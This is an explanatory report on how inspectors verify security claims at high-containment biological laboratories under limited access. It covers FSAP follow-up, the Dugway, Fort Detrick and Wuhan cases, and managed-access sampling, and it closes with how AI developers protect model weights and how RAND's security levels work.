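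### How quickly the report arrives

The Federal Select Agent Program aims to issue its final report within 30 business days, counting from the Monday after the inspection ends. In 2025 it issued 164 final reports, taking 19 business days on average, and 144 of them (88%) met the target. In its annual summary, the program attributes 19 of the 20 late reports to that autumn's gap in government funding. The other was one day late. All reports had been on time in each of the three previous years.

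FSAP handles urgent findings faster. It tells the laboratory about a significant danger at once and has 10 business days to issue a formal immediate action. The laboratory then has another 10 business days to respond. FSAP issued two immediate actions in 2025, after an average of six business days.

These figures measure how quickly FSAP sends reports to laboratories, not how long repairs take. A programme could issue every report on time while a broken door went unrepaired for a year. To judge the whole process, a reader would also need the time from discovery to confirmed repair, broken down by severity.

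### Confirming a repair

A finding stays open until the laboratory gives an adequate response and FSAP marks it "closed". Laboratories can upload proof of their repairs to the programme's electronic system, so an inspector can close a finding without seeing the room again.

FSAP can also close a finding "conditionally" when the laboratory has not fully resolved it but needs to do nothing more for now, for example if a spare part is months away and the laboratory has suspended the work that depends on it. FSAP used this option only five times from 2019 to 2022. A conditional closure is more informative than an ordinary one because it shows that the repair is unfinished.

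In the 2018 study of internal inspections, HHS OIG asked 24 CDC inspectors how they confirmed that laboratories had fixed problems found in their own internal inspections. Nineteen said they relied on documents, 15 on seeing the repair and seven on interviews, with some using more than one method. Nine did not mention looking at the repair. CDC inspectors may be stricter about problems they find themselves.

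Each method has a different weakness. An invoice shows that the laboratory bought a lock, but not that the lock works. An inspector can see that the lock is on the door, but may not learn whether it caused the fault. Interviews can reveal whether staff know about a new procedure, although staff may repeat what their manager told them that morning.

Many repairs are meant to change behaviour, and documents are particularly weak evidence that behaviour has changed. Of the 15 laboratories that described how they fixed their own findings, 11 had introduced new training and eight had changed plans or procedures. A training sign-in sheet, for example, cannot show whether people stopped lending keycards afterwards.

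If the original problem was a missing paragraph in a document, the inspector can check the repair by reading the new paragraph, without returning to the site. The inspector needs to return when the fault could only be discovered in the building, when the repair depends on staff habits, or when the finding was serious or had recurred after an earlier repair. If the repair depends on habits, the inspector should wait a few months before returning, because staff are likely to follow a new procedure closely in its first weeks.

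FSAP counts repeat findings, which give some indication of whether repairs last. It recorded 39 in 2019 and 15 to 25 in each of the next four years. Repeat findings about security fell from six to none. The decline is encouraging, but inspectors can record a repeat only if they examine the same control again.

### One finding from discovery to closure

Suppose an inspector at a Tier 1 laboratory finds that a door fails to lock on three of five attempts. The laboratory needs three barriers around the agent and has four, including this door, so the team grades the finding as moderate. If it had only three, the faulty door would leave it one short, and FSAP could order immediate action.

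The report arrives in early April. The laboratory replaces the lock and uploads the locksmith's invoice, a photograph of the new lock and a sign-in sheet from a staff briefing on closing doors. The documents are genuine, and the locksmith tried the lock ten times without a failure. FSAP closes the finding on 20 April.

The finding is recorded as closed, but the door still doesn't lock reliably. In the afternoon, when more of the laboratory's ventilated cabinets are running, the inward airflow pushes against the door and keeps the bolt from reaching its slot. The locksmith came at eight in the morning, when fewer cabinets were running, and replaced a lock that had nothing wrong with it.

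The inspector could have caught this by asking why the door had failed on some attempts and not others. "Faulty lock" is a poor answer because it does not explain the two successes. The laboratory might then have compared mornings with afternoons and noticed the airflow.

Repeating the original test under the original conditions would also have exposed the fault. A door that fails 60% of the time has only about a 1% chance of locking five times in a row. But if a partial repair had reduced the failures to 10%, five attempts would miss the fault more often than not. The inspector would need 29 attempts, by the sampling formula for records, for a 95% chance of catching a fault that frequent.

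To close the finding for good, the laboratory would fit a stronger door closer and check other doors exposed to the same airflow. An inspector would then watch the afternoon test, either in person or by video while a colleague ran it. A month or two later, the inspector would check the access system's log for times when the door stayed unlocked. The finding should remain open until then, with a guard or a temporary bolt in place.

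### Live anthrax from Dugway

In May 2015 the Department of Defense discovered that one of its laboratories, at the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax bacteria that staff thought were dead. GAO told Congress in 2017 that nearly 200 other laboratories around the world had received the live bacteria over 12 years.

The fault lay in inactivation, the process of destroying a pathogen's ability to cause harm while preserving features that researchers need. The select agent rules do not cover properly inactivated material, so once a laboratory declares a sample inactivated, it can send the sample out without the usual approval. The recipients' safety then depends on the sender's own test, a form of self-report.

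Such a test can easily miss a few live spores. Suppose ten remain in a vial and the laboratory tries to grow bacteria from 5% of the contents. If the spores are spread at random, there is about a 60% chance that the tested portion contains none of them. The laboratory would then see no growth and ship the other 95%, with all ten live spores in it.

The lack of a clear standard for inactivation is a more convincing explanation than long gaps between inspections. On a three-year cycle, Dugway's registration would have come up for renewal about four times during those 12 years. More frequent visits would probably have made little difference if inspectors had used the same list, which contained no such standard. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that federal guidance on developing and validating inactivation methods was limited, and that laboratories applied different levels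 of rigour. The programme did not add clear definitions of inactivation and of a validated procedure to its rules and guidance until early 2017.

Follow-up was also weak across the programme. FSAP's reporting form did not ask laboratories to identify failed inactivation. FSAP knew of ten such incidents from 2003 to 2015, and GAO found another 11. With about half the cases missing from its count, FSAP was unlikely to notice that laboratories were making the same mistake. It added "inactivation failure" to the form in November 2017.

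The army's own investigation also found that senior managers had contributed to "a culture of complacency" in which staff did not always follow the rules, according to Navy Times' *Here's how the Pentagon will make sure it never accidentally mails live* (2018). An inspector who compared written procedures with actual work might have noticed this, but the larger problem was that even staff who followed every step could have shipped live spores if the procedure itself was unsound.

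The army's report made 35 recommendations. By March 2018 the Department of Defense counted 18 as implemented and 17 as under way, but GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the department had no approach for measuring whether the changes worked. This is the Door 214 problem on a larger scale, since a department can complete every listed action without removing the cause. GAO recommended that the army assess whether the changes had resolved the original problems, and has since closed the recommendation as implemented.

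### The suspension at Fort Detrick

In July 2019 the CDC ordered the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work with select agents. The institute studies some of the most dangerous pathogens, including Ebola virus, and has level 4 laboratories.

According to press reports at the time, the problems began when a flood in May 2018 wrecked the steam plant used to sterilize laboratory wastewater. The institute stopped work for months and then switched to a chemical system, which required new procedures inside the laboratories. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found that staff did not follow those procedures consistently and that the new system had leaks and mechanical faults. The army said that nothing dangerous had escaped. The CDC allowed some work to resume in November 2019.

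Unlike at Dugway, the inspectors found the problem, and the CDC used its power to stop the work. Inspectors already examined wastewater treatment, so the control list was not at fault here either. The weakness was in what happened between the change of system and the inspection. The flood made any earlier approval of the steam plant useless, and staff needed to learn new habits as well as use new equipment.

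Either the test or the follow-up was at fault, depending on what the CDC examined before the institute restarted. If the CDC approved the design without watching people use the system, the test was too narrow. If staff worked correctly at first and then became careless, an earlier return visit might have caught the decline. In either case, yearly inspections of level 4 laboratories left time for problems to develop, and a visit a month or two after the restart would have been a sensible precaution.

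### GAO's criticism and the programme's replies

GAO examined FSAP in two reports. The 2016 report focused on failed inactivation and uneven enforcement. FSAP had referred several laboratories to investigators after inactivation failures, but did not refer two 2014 incidents at HHS's own laboratories. GAO found no consistent written criteria to justify the difference. CDC reviewers had already proposed a trial of severity scores in 2015. FSAP responded to GAO in September 2017 with the severity document described above, and issued joint enforcement procedures in 2018.

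GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) criticised FSAP's inspections. Some experts and laboratory representatives were concerned that the programme's reviews might not target the riskiest activities, partly because it had never formally assessed which activities those were. GAO also found continuing gaps in staffing and training. The concern about targeting came from interviews and an expert meeting, so it is a reason to examine how FSAP chooses its inspections, but it does not measure how often FSAP chooses badly.

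Both departments agreed with all 11 recommendations from 2017. The two offices assessed their training needs that December. By September 2020, they had developed 12 joint courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones. They also assessed staffing and began using their electronic system to move people where they were needed.

FSAP now uses scores to schedule inspections according to risk. The CDC office's complexity score, for example, is based on each laboratory's registration and compliance history. GAO accepted this approach and has closed all the recommendations from both reports as implemented.

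The scoring answers only part of the criticism, because GAO had asked FSAP to identify the riskiest activities and the scores rank laboratories. A high score can lead to more frequent inspections, but inspectors can't use it to decide whether to spend more time on inactivation than on training files. The compliance part of a score also depends on what earlier inspections found, so a laboratory with a hidden fault like Dugway's could have a good score because nobody had tested for that fault.

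In a separate 2016 review of how federal departments oversee their own laboratories, GAO made 33 recommendations, including that departments set time frames for carrying out safety recommendations. Six departments agreed with all of them. Two replied that some required no further action, and GAO disagreed.

### How long to rely on a result

An inspection result describes a control on the day of the test, and how long it can be relied on depends on the control. A concrete wall is likely to be unchanged a year later, but a list of approved staff can be wrong the next day. The following periods are rough suggestions for readers of inspection reports, not FSAP rules.

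| Control | How long to rely on a good result | What should cancel it early |
|---|---|---|
| Walls and fixed barriers | Until the next full inspection | Building work, or a move to more dangerous agents |
| Locks, alarms and cameras | A few months, or longer if logs show continuous operation | A software change, a power failure or repeated false alarms |
| List of people with access | Days or weeks | A departure, a dismissal or a lost card |
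| Staff following a procedure | A few months | New managers, new equipment or high turnover |
| Inactivation method | Until the method, equipment or batch size changes | A live sample at any laboratory that uses the same method |

A three-year-old result is weak evidence that a control still works if the control can fail unnoticed. Suppose an alarm has a 2% chance of failing in any month and nobody would notice. The chance that it still works is about 78% after a year (0.98^12) and 48% after three years. A reader who wants to be at least 90% sure that the alarm works can rely on the result for only about five months.

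An inspection result goes out of date faster when it covers several controls. If security depends on ten independent controls with the same failure rate, the chance that all ten still work after three months is about 55%. The real failure rate will differ from site to site, and an inspector can estimate it from repair records. Routine self-tests can also keep a result valid for longer, if they detect failures and someone outside the laboratory occasionally checks the tests.

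Some events should cancel more than one result. A theft or an unexplained loss should prompt a new test of every control on the route to the missing agent. If an inspector finds that a laboratory falsified one record, every conclusion based on records from the same people needs new evidence. FSAP already conducts compliance inspections in response to particular events, but describes them as rare. A reader who learns of such an event should therefore ask the laboratory for a new test of the affected controls rather than wait for FSAP to withdraw its earlier result.

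## Verifying a claim when access is limited

Most checkers, including anyone who audits an AI developer, lack FSAP's legal power to enter, so they depend on what the host allows. A host may close certain rooms, withhold records, prevent staff interviews or give the team one day for a week's work. The checker then has to find the best evidence still available and conclude only what it supports.

### Reasons for refusing access

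Hosts often have good reasons to refuse access. A military laboratory may hold state secrets unrelated to the control in question, and a drug company may be developing a process it has not yet patented. Details of alarms and guard shifts would help a burglar. A government may object to foreign officials searching its territory, especially if their own countries do not accept the same searches. Staff have a right to keep their medical records private.

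A host with something to hide can give the same reasons for limiting access as an honest one, so the checker learns more from how the host responds to an offer that addresses its stated concern. If a laboratory withholds a door's alarm log on the grounds that it shows when the guards change shifts, the checker can offer to read the log on site, with the guards' names and shift times covered, and to take no copy. A laboratory worried only about burglars has little reason to refuse. If it then objects that the log is a trade secret, its first reason was probably not the real one.

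If a host lists its secret rooms before the checker chooses which rooms to see, it cannot tailor the list to those choices. A room declared secret only after the checker asks to see it deserves more suspicion. The checker can also ask who has already been inside a secret room. A laboratory that has shown the room to visiting politicians will struggle to explain why an inspector with a security clearance must stay out.

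A refusal is stronger evidence of a breach when honest hosts rarely refuse. In a hypothetical case, a checker initially puts the chance of a serious breach at 10% and expects 90% of hosts with a breach to refuse a certain request. If 60% of honest hosts would also refuse, a refusal raises the chance of a breach only to about 14%. If just 10% of honest hosts would refuse, it raises the chance to 50%. A checker should therefore narrow a refused request until the host's stated reason no longer applies. Few honest hosts will refuse the narrower request, so a second refusal is stronger evidence of a breach than the first.

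### Managed access, step by step

Managed access is a set of rules that lets an inspector check a claim while the host protects secrets irrelevant to the check. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed managed-access rules for its "challenge inspections". According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a member country that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection at any facility, declared or undeclared.

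The procedure is in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*:

1. The requesting country names the site and the suspected breach. The host country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording which vehicles leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of their arrival, the host takes the inspectors to the site's boundary, even if the two sides still disagree about where it runs. The inspectors then monitor the exits themselves and may take air, soil and waste samples just outside the boundary.
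4. The host briefs the inspectors and may point out equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors write a plan naming the areas they want to enter.
5. The two sides negotiate access to each place. The host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
6. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more.
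7. The inspectors report what they found. They must also assess how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this allowed them to do their job.

While negotiating access, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict what the inspectors record, for example by limiting the analysis of a sample to whether certain listed chemicals are present, so that the result does not reveal a company's recipe. It can let the inspectors pick a given number of buildings at random instead of opening every one. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

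In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If the inspectors are looking for a 5,000-litre tank, the host can show that the object under the cover is only the size of a desk without revealing what it is. The host may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach.

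Inspectors cannot force the host to lift the cover. If the host refuses and offers nothing in return, their main recourse is to say so in the final report's assessment of access, which other countries can read.

#### Where the procedure leaves gaps

A host that uses all the time allowed has at least five days between learning the location and opening the site (12 hours plus 108). For roughly the first day, nobody has to record what leaves. Until the inspectors reach the boundary, the host can keep the exit records itself, which makes them another self-report. Even after they arrive, the inspectors are not allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site.

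These gaps matter more for pathogens, which a scientist can carry out in a small vial, than for chemical weapons, which a country is likely to make with tanks and pipework. Anyone who uses the procedure for a high-containment laboratory should shorten the delay or assume the host had time to change the inventory.

The procedure also has no track record. As of 2020, no country had requested a challenge inspection, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), whose subtitle calls the idea "uncharted territory".

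### Letting inspectors choose rooms at random

Suppose a site has 40 rooms, two of which break the rules, and the host lets inspectors enter 10 that they choose at random. The inspectors miss both bad rooms only if both are among the 30 rooms they don't enter. The chance of this is 30/40 for the first bad room and then 29/39 for the second:

(30/40) × (29/39) = 0.56

The inspectors therefore have a 44% chance of entering at least one bad room. If they may enter 20 rooms, the chance of missing both bad rooms is (20/40) × (19/39) = 0.24, so the chance of entering at least one is 76%. The table gives the results for other numbers of bad rooms.

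| Rooms entered, out of 40 | 1 bad room | 2 bad rooms | 4 bad rooms | 8 bad rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 44% | 70% | 92% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 31 | 78% | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Random access therefore detects widespread problems well but can easily miss a single hidden room. A site with two bad rooms would pass 56% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of compliance. The 44% chance of discovery may still deter a laboratory that would lose its registration if caught.

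The figures also depend on inspectors recognizing a bad room when they enter it. If they miss the fault half the time, perhaps because covers hide part of the room, their chance of detecting at least one of two bad rooms falls from 44% to 24%.

#### How a host can defeat the draw

As with records, a host that picks the 10 rooms itself can show only good ones. Letting the host exclude even a few rooms from the draw can cause the same problem, because it can declare the two bad rooms secret and open all the others without risk.

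To prevent this, the inspectors should number every room on the floor plan, including those they aren't allowed to enter, and draw rooms at random from the full list. If they draw a room they can't enter, they should record it as drawn but not seen and ask the host for other proof, without picking a replacement. They should also check that the plan is complete, for example by counting doors and windows from outside, because a room missing from the plan cannot be drawn.

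A host can also move the evidence. If the inspectors announce all 10 rooms on Monday and visit them over three days, staff have time to carry unregistered vials to one of the other 30. The inspectors should draw one room at a time and go straight there, while a colleague watches the corridor.

Staff could still move the vials into a room that the inspectors have already visited. Leaving visited rooms in the draw removes this hiding place but slightly lowers the chance of hitting a bad room. Each draw then has a 2 in 40 chance of hitting one, and ten draws have a 40% chance of hitting at least one (1 − 0.95^10), compared with 44% when the inspectors never repeat a room. Random choice works better for fixed controls than for small, portable material because a missing alarm or a gap in a wall is harder to move.

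### Five cases compared

The table compares what the hosts agreed to, what the visitors got, and what they concluded. The first case concerns the smallpox virus, which the World Health Organization (WHO) allows only two laboratories to hold, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

| Case | Access agreed | Access given | Conclusion drawn |
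|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's inspection of the CDC's smallpox laboratory, 2017 | An inspection every two years | Five days, including one full day inspecting the facilities; the laboratory was shut | The laboratory met international levels of biosafety and biosecurity |
| British and American visits to Russia, 1993–94 | Any non-military biological site, with sampling and interviews | Four facilities, none of them military | The visits did not settle whether Russia had ended its weapons programme |
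| Peer visits under the Biological Weapons Convention | Whatever the inviting country offers | Sites that the host selects | A report by the visitors, who have no power to declare a breach |
| International mission to Wuhan, 2021 | A joint study with Chinese experts | Conversations with laboratory staff, but no physical inspection | A laboratory incident was "extremely unlikely" |
| WHO's advisory group on the origins of COVID-19, 2021–25 | None; WHO sent requests | No health records, audits or safety documents from the Wuhan laboratories | A laboratory incident could be neither confirmed nor ruled out |

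#### The smallpox repositories

A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, calls for inspections every two years of the two laboratories that store variola virus, which causes smallpox. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the visits usually take place after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for yearly maintenance. The inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus, but they don't see anyone working with it.

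When a WHO team inspected the CDC in Atlanta in May 2017, only two of the inspectors could enter the long-term virus store, and the team did not observe any practical work (WHO, 2018). Anticipating this difficulty, earlier inspectors had asked the CDC for a way to record its laboratory practices, such as archived security video. The 2017 team chose footage of staff transferring material out of the laboratory and found that the transfer followed the written procedure.

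This was a good substitute because the inspectors chose the footage and the staff had probably not been performing for them. But the footage covers one transfer, and the CDC keeps video only for a set period. The inspectors could conclude only that staff followed the procedure on that occasion.

The team also handled a missing document well. It asked for the CDC's procedure for testing fumigation in its isolation hospital, did not receive it, and left that part of an earlier finding open. The missing document did not justify closing the finding or writing a new one that the fumigation did not work.

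The overall conclusion is less careful, because WHO stated that the laboratory met "international levels of biosafety and biosecurity" without specifying those levels. The team organized its visit around a European laboratory standard but did not assess whether the CDC met it. The published section on security is also short, and WHO removes sensitive details before publishing such reports. The section states that the team had no security concerns but does not identify the doors or alarms it tested.

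Both hosts accept the same kind of inspection, which makes it harder for either to refuse one on grounds of sovereignty. Two VECTOR representatives observed the 2017 inspection in Atlanta but did not attend the team's closed discussions or the presentation of its results.

The arrangement does not guarantee timely visits. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists an inspection of VECTOR in early 2019 and the next in October 2023. In September 2019, an explosion hit a building at VECTOR, and the centre stated that no work with biological materials took place there (The Moscow Times, 2019). That statement was a self-attestation, and WHO's list shows no inspection for the next four years.

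The pandemic explains part of the gap. WHO rescheduled its visits and planned one to VECTOR for December 2021, then postponed it again because of the inspectors' availability (WHO, 2022). WHO lists no visit to VECTOR in 2022 either. Visits have since resumed, most recently to VECTOR in November 2025 and to the CDC in spring 2026. WHO (2026) reported nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, but asked for an action plan on other points.

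#### The visits of the early 1990s

In September 1992, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement on ending the biological weapons programme that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union. It allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews, and audio and video recording. Russian teams could make comparable visits to American and British sites. The three governments left the terms for military sites to later talks.

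British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a UK parliamentary answer. Russian teams made return visits, including some to plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer. These return visits gave Russia equal treatment but exposed the trade secrets of a company that was not a party to the dispute.

The governments never agreed on terms for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped. This left the main question open, because a country could continue a secret weapons programme at sites closed to visitors. It was as if the host had removed the most suspicious rooms from the list before a random draw. Even a perfect result at the four facilities would have supported a conclusion only about those four. In the 2020s, the US government still accused Russia of running an offensive biological weapons programme.

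#### Peer visits and the talks on inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Some members have instead invited experts from other countries to visit their laboratories. In 2018, Georgia let a group of foreign experts into the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, which Russia had accused of weapons work. The visitors reported seeing nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Russia did not take part and continued to make the accusation.

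A peer visit can test a specific allegation, such as a claim that a certain building contains a production line. It is much weaker evidence about a whole country, because the host chooses the laboratory, the date and usually the programme. A government with one secret laboratory and 20 open ones will invite visitors to an open one. The visit would be more informative if the host listed all 21 laboratories and let the visitors pick one at random on the day.

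Klotz (2019) describes a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that included visits to randomly selected sites and rapid investigations of suspected weapons work. The United States withdrew from negotiations on the protocol in 2001 because its officials doubted that anyone could verify the development of biological weapons, and the Obama administration later took the same view.

The doubt has some basis, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. An inspector may see everything in a plant and still not know its purpose. Supporters can reply that inspections make cheating harder even when they don't rule it out. The objection is also weaker for security controls, since an inspector can test a lock without judging anyone's intentions.

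In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. At its December 2023 meeting, several countries, including Russia and China, supported some form of routine industry inspection. The United States questioned the value of such inspections, partly because the world has so many life-science laboratories. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work. The talks have not produced an inspectorate, so visits still depend on invitations.

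#### The Wuhan laboratories

The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China. Investigators were interested in two laboratories there, one at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studies bat coronaviruses, and one at the local disease control centre. An international team travelled to the city in January and February 2021 for a joint study with Chinese experts.

WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), written by an advisory group of outside scientists, describes how little the mission team could check at the laboratories. The team made no physical inspection, and the institute's representatives assured it verbally that staff followed the proper procedures. The mission's report nevertheless rated a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general said at the time that the mission's assessment had not been extensive enough. The rating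 may turn out to be correct, but the institute's verbal assurances could not justify it.

The advisory group, which WHO set up later in 2021, recommended interviews with laboratory staff and a review of inventories, safety records and staff absences during 2019. WHO asked the Chinese government for further investigations, audit files and interviews. The government refused and proposed similar investigations at laboratories in other countries. China's National Health Commission says it has shared all relevant data, according to members of the group quoted by Science-Based Medicine.

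China's demand for equal treatment is defensible, and both the smallpox inspections and the 1990s visits had met such a demand. The advisory group also recommended following up any evidence about laboratories elsewhere. But investigating an American laboratory would not show whether the Wuhan laboratories were safe, so the proposal sets a condition for access but cannot replace the missing records. Some requests could also have been narrowed. If the objection was to releasing health records, for example, an independent doctor could have read them and reported only how many staff were ill each week.

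Other governments withheld evidence too. WHO asked for the data behind American intelligence reports but did not receive it. According to one of those reports, a US agency had judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory-related incident was most likely. The German government told WHO that its own report was still in preparation. If outsiders cannot examine the evidence for an accusation, it is a self-report, just as a laboratory's assurance is.

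The advisory group judged that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals to people, but it said it could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. The evidence on animals came largely from outside the laboratories, including market-stall swabs that contained both the virus and the DNA of animals that can catch it. Most of the evidence on laboratory safety was in the laboratories' own files. The group reported seeing no evidence of an accident beyond speculation, but it was unlikely to see any without those files.

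The group had to defend this wording against one of the report's authors, who objected to evaluating the laboratory question at all, and against some American reports that had leaned towards an accident without presenting new evidence. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members repeated that nobody could be certain without more information. WHO (2025) also kept all hypotheses open and listed what China had not shared.

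### Inspecting from a distance

If a host or a pandemic keeps inspectors away, they can ask to see the site by live video. They should direct the camera themselves, choose rooms at random during the call and ask for actions that nobody could have rehearsed, such as opening the third freezer on the left, which a recording from the day before could not show. Live video can show that a door has a sensor. It can also show that the sensor works if someone opens the door while a second camera is on the alarm panel.

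The inspectors still cannot see what happens off camera. While one employee films a locked freezer, another could be removing an unlocked one from the next room. Remote inspectors may also focus more on documents because they are easier to examine on a screen, as FSAP warned about its own remote inspections.

A written notice gives inspectors little to check. In April 2021, one of the CDC's two long-term smallpox freezers failed, and staff moved the samples to another freezer until August. The CDC informed WHO in writing and reported that the move followed established procedures. WHO's inspectors did not return until May 2022. WHO could have used live video of both freezers to confirm that the samples were where the CDC said they were. Counting the samples in a few randomly chosen boxes would have tested the inventory.

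A programme can measure what its remote inspections miss by sending a second team to the same rooms within a few days. The second team should not see the remote team's notes before its visit. If the second team finds eight faults and the remote team found only five of them, readers will know roughly how far to trust the next remote result.

### Reporting what was not shown

A checker who could not test a control should report it as "not shown" and give the reason. If the checker marks it as a pass, the host benefits from refusing access, and other hosts will learn to refuse access wherever their controls are weakest. Marking it as a fail accuses the host of a fault that nobody has seen, and a host that refused in order to protect a genuine secret then has no reason to cooperate on anything else.

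How a checker counts untested controls can change the headline result. Suppose that, of 40 controls, 25 passed, 3 failed and the host prevented tests of the other 12. Leaving out the 12 gives a pass rate of 89%, while counting them as failures gives 63%. Neither figure shows that the host refused tests. An accurate summary would state that between 25 and 37 of the 40 controls work, and that the range is due entirely to the host's refusals.

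A clear entry for a refused test would read, "The host did not let us test the storeroom alarm, citing guard security, and declined to run the test while we watched by video. We could not confirm whether the alarm works." The reader can then see what the checker asked for, how the host responded and who made the decision.

Someone who has to act on the report may still treat a missing answer as a reason for caution. A laboratory deciding whether to send anthrax bacteria to the host could reasonably wait until the alarm has passed a test. A regulator can go further if the law requires the host to prove compliance, because failing to provide proof is then itself a breach. In both cases, the checker still reports "not shown", and the laboratory or regulator decides how to act on that result.

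The table lists substitutes for common kinds of denied access, with the strongest conclusion that each can justify if the evidence is good.

| What the host denies | Substitute evidence | Strongest conclusion still justified |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the rooms | A random draw from the full list of rooms, with closed rooms left in | The rooms entered were in order; the others are not shown, and the report gives the chance of missing a fault |
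| A full view of one room or object | A look from the doorway, or a partly lifted cover | The visible part does not match the suspected breach |
| A complete alarm log | Extracts for days that the checker picks, compared with police records of arrivals | The alarm worked and responders came on those days |
| Interviews with current staff | Former staff, or video of work that the checker selects | Staff followed the procedure on the occasions described or filmed |
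| Staff health records | Weekly counts of illness from an independent doctor who has read the records | The period had no unusual number of illnesses; single infections are not ruled out |
| Enough time | The most dangerous routes first, then a random sample of the rest | The controls tested worked that day; the remainder are not shown |
| A visit in person | Live video that the inspector directs | The control was present, and worked if someone tested it on camera |
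| Any test or record, with only a verbal assurance offered | None | The host states that the control is in place; whether it is in place is not shown |

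## What AI developers claim about their security, and how those claims have held up

No US agency registers AI developers and regularly inspects their security, as FSAP does with laboratories. Outsiders learn about developers' security mostly from the developers' own policies and announcements, and occasionally from an incident that shows a control was missing.

### What a developer has to protect

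AI developers must protect their model weights because anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organization RAND, cites a reported $78 million for the computing needed to train GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent to generate about 750 words with such a model. A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

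The developer also has to protect its training systems, meaning the computers, code and data that produce the weights. Someone who tampers with them could change how a future model behaves without stealing anything.

Developers test whether a model can break into computers by letting it attack practice targets inside a closed environment, often called a sandbox. The sandbox protects the people outside, as inward airflow does in a level 3 laboratory.

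### Where the laboratory comparison holds and fails

Laboratories and AI developers both have to let staff work with dangerous material every day, so both have to worry about employees with valid access. They also both use several barriers in case one fails, and write their own security plans.

An inventory count can reveal a stolen vial of pathogen but not a stolen copy of a model, because copying leaves the original weights in place. The checker has to look for signs of copying in records of who opened the files and how much data left the building.

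Model weights are large files, so limiting the bandwidth out of the storage system slows theft. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out carries one megabyte per second, copying them all would take about 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. At one gigabyte per second, it would take 33 minutes. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits very useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

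A limit on data does not protect research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can learn some techniques from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

Weights are also stored in more places than a pathogen usually is, and one poorly protected copy defeats the protection of all the others. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the developer's own use of the model, the service it sells to the public, and computers where a separate organization runs the model. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, adds that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

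This makes sampling harder. A laboratory inspector can check a floor plan by counting doors and windows from outside, but nobody can count copies of a file that way. A random sample of storage systems can only include systems on the developer's own list, and forgotten copies are the most likely to be missing from that list.

A US AI developer needs no licence to hold model weights and can move them to a new data centre without seeking approval. A laboratory must amend its registration before it uses a new room for select agents.

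### RAND's five security levels

RAND published the best-known list of security controls for AI developers. It defines five levels by the attackers that a system at each level should stop, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; a log of access |
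| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their ordinary operations | Output limits built into hardware; staged attempts to steal the weights; four layers |
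| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for models in public use; eight layers |

The staged thefts at level 4 are like opening an alarmed door to see whether anyone comes. Other items are harder to check. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether an access log exists but could easily disagree about whether a security team has "general increased capacity", which RAND asks for at levels 3 and 4.

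RAND based the levels on a review of written sources and interviews with about 30 experts, including AI company staff and government security specialists. The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about whether the strongest attackers could be stopped. Some thought the level 3 controls would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Some experts wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or unrealistic.

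For these reasons, RAND offers its lists as a starting point that security teams should adapt, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. No organization certifies that developers meet RAND's levels, so a developer that claims to meet level 3 is attesting to its own security, even though RAND wrote the list.

*Securing AI Model Weights* lists Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, as a co-author. He has relevant expertise, but his company may also benefit if developers decide they need more security.

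In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve with existing products. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now sets out detailed controls for it. The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and states only what a developer must add or change. An organization that already uses the catalogue can see what is new, and a checker has more precise wording to work from than RAND's short labels.

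All of RAND's levels concern the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They were not designed to stop a model from accessing external systems during a test, so a developer could truthfully claim a high level and still have a badly configured sandbox.

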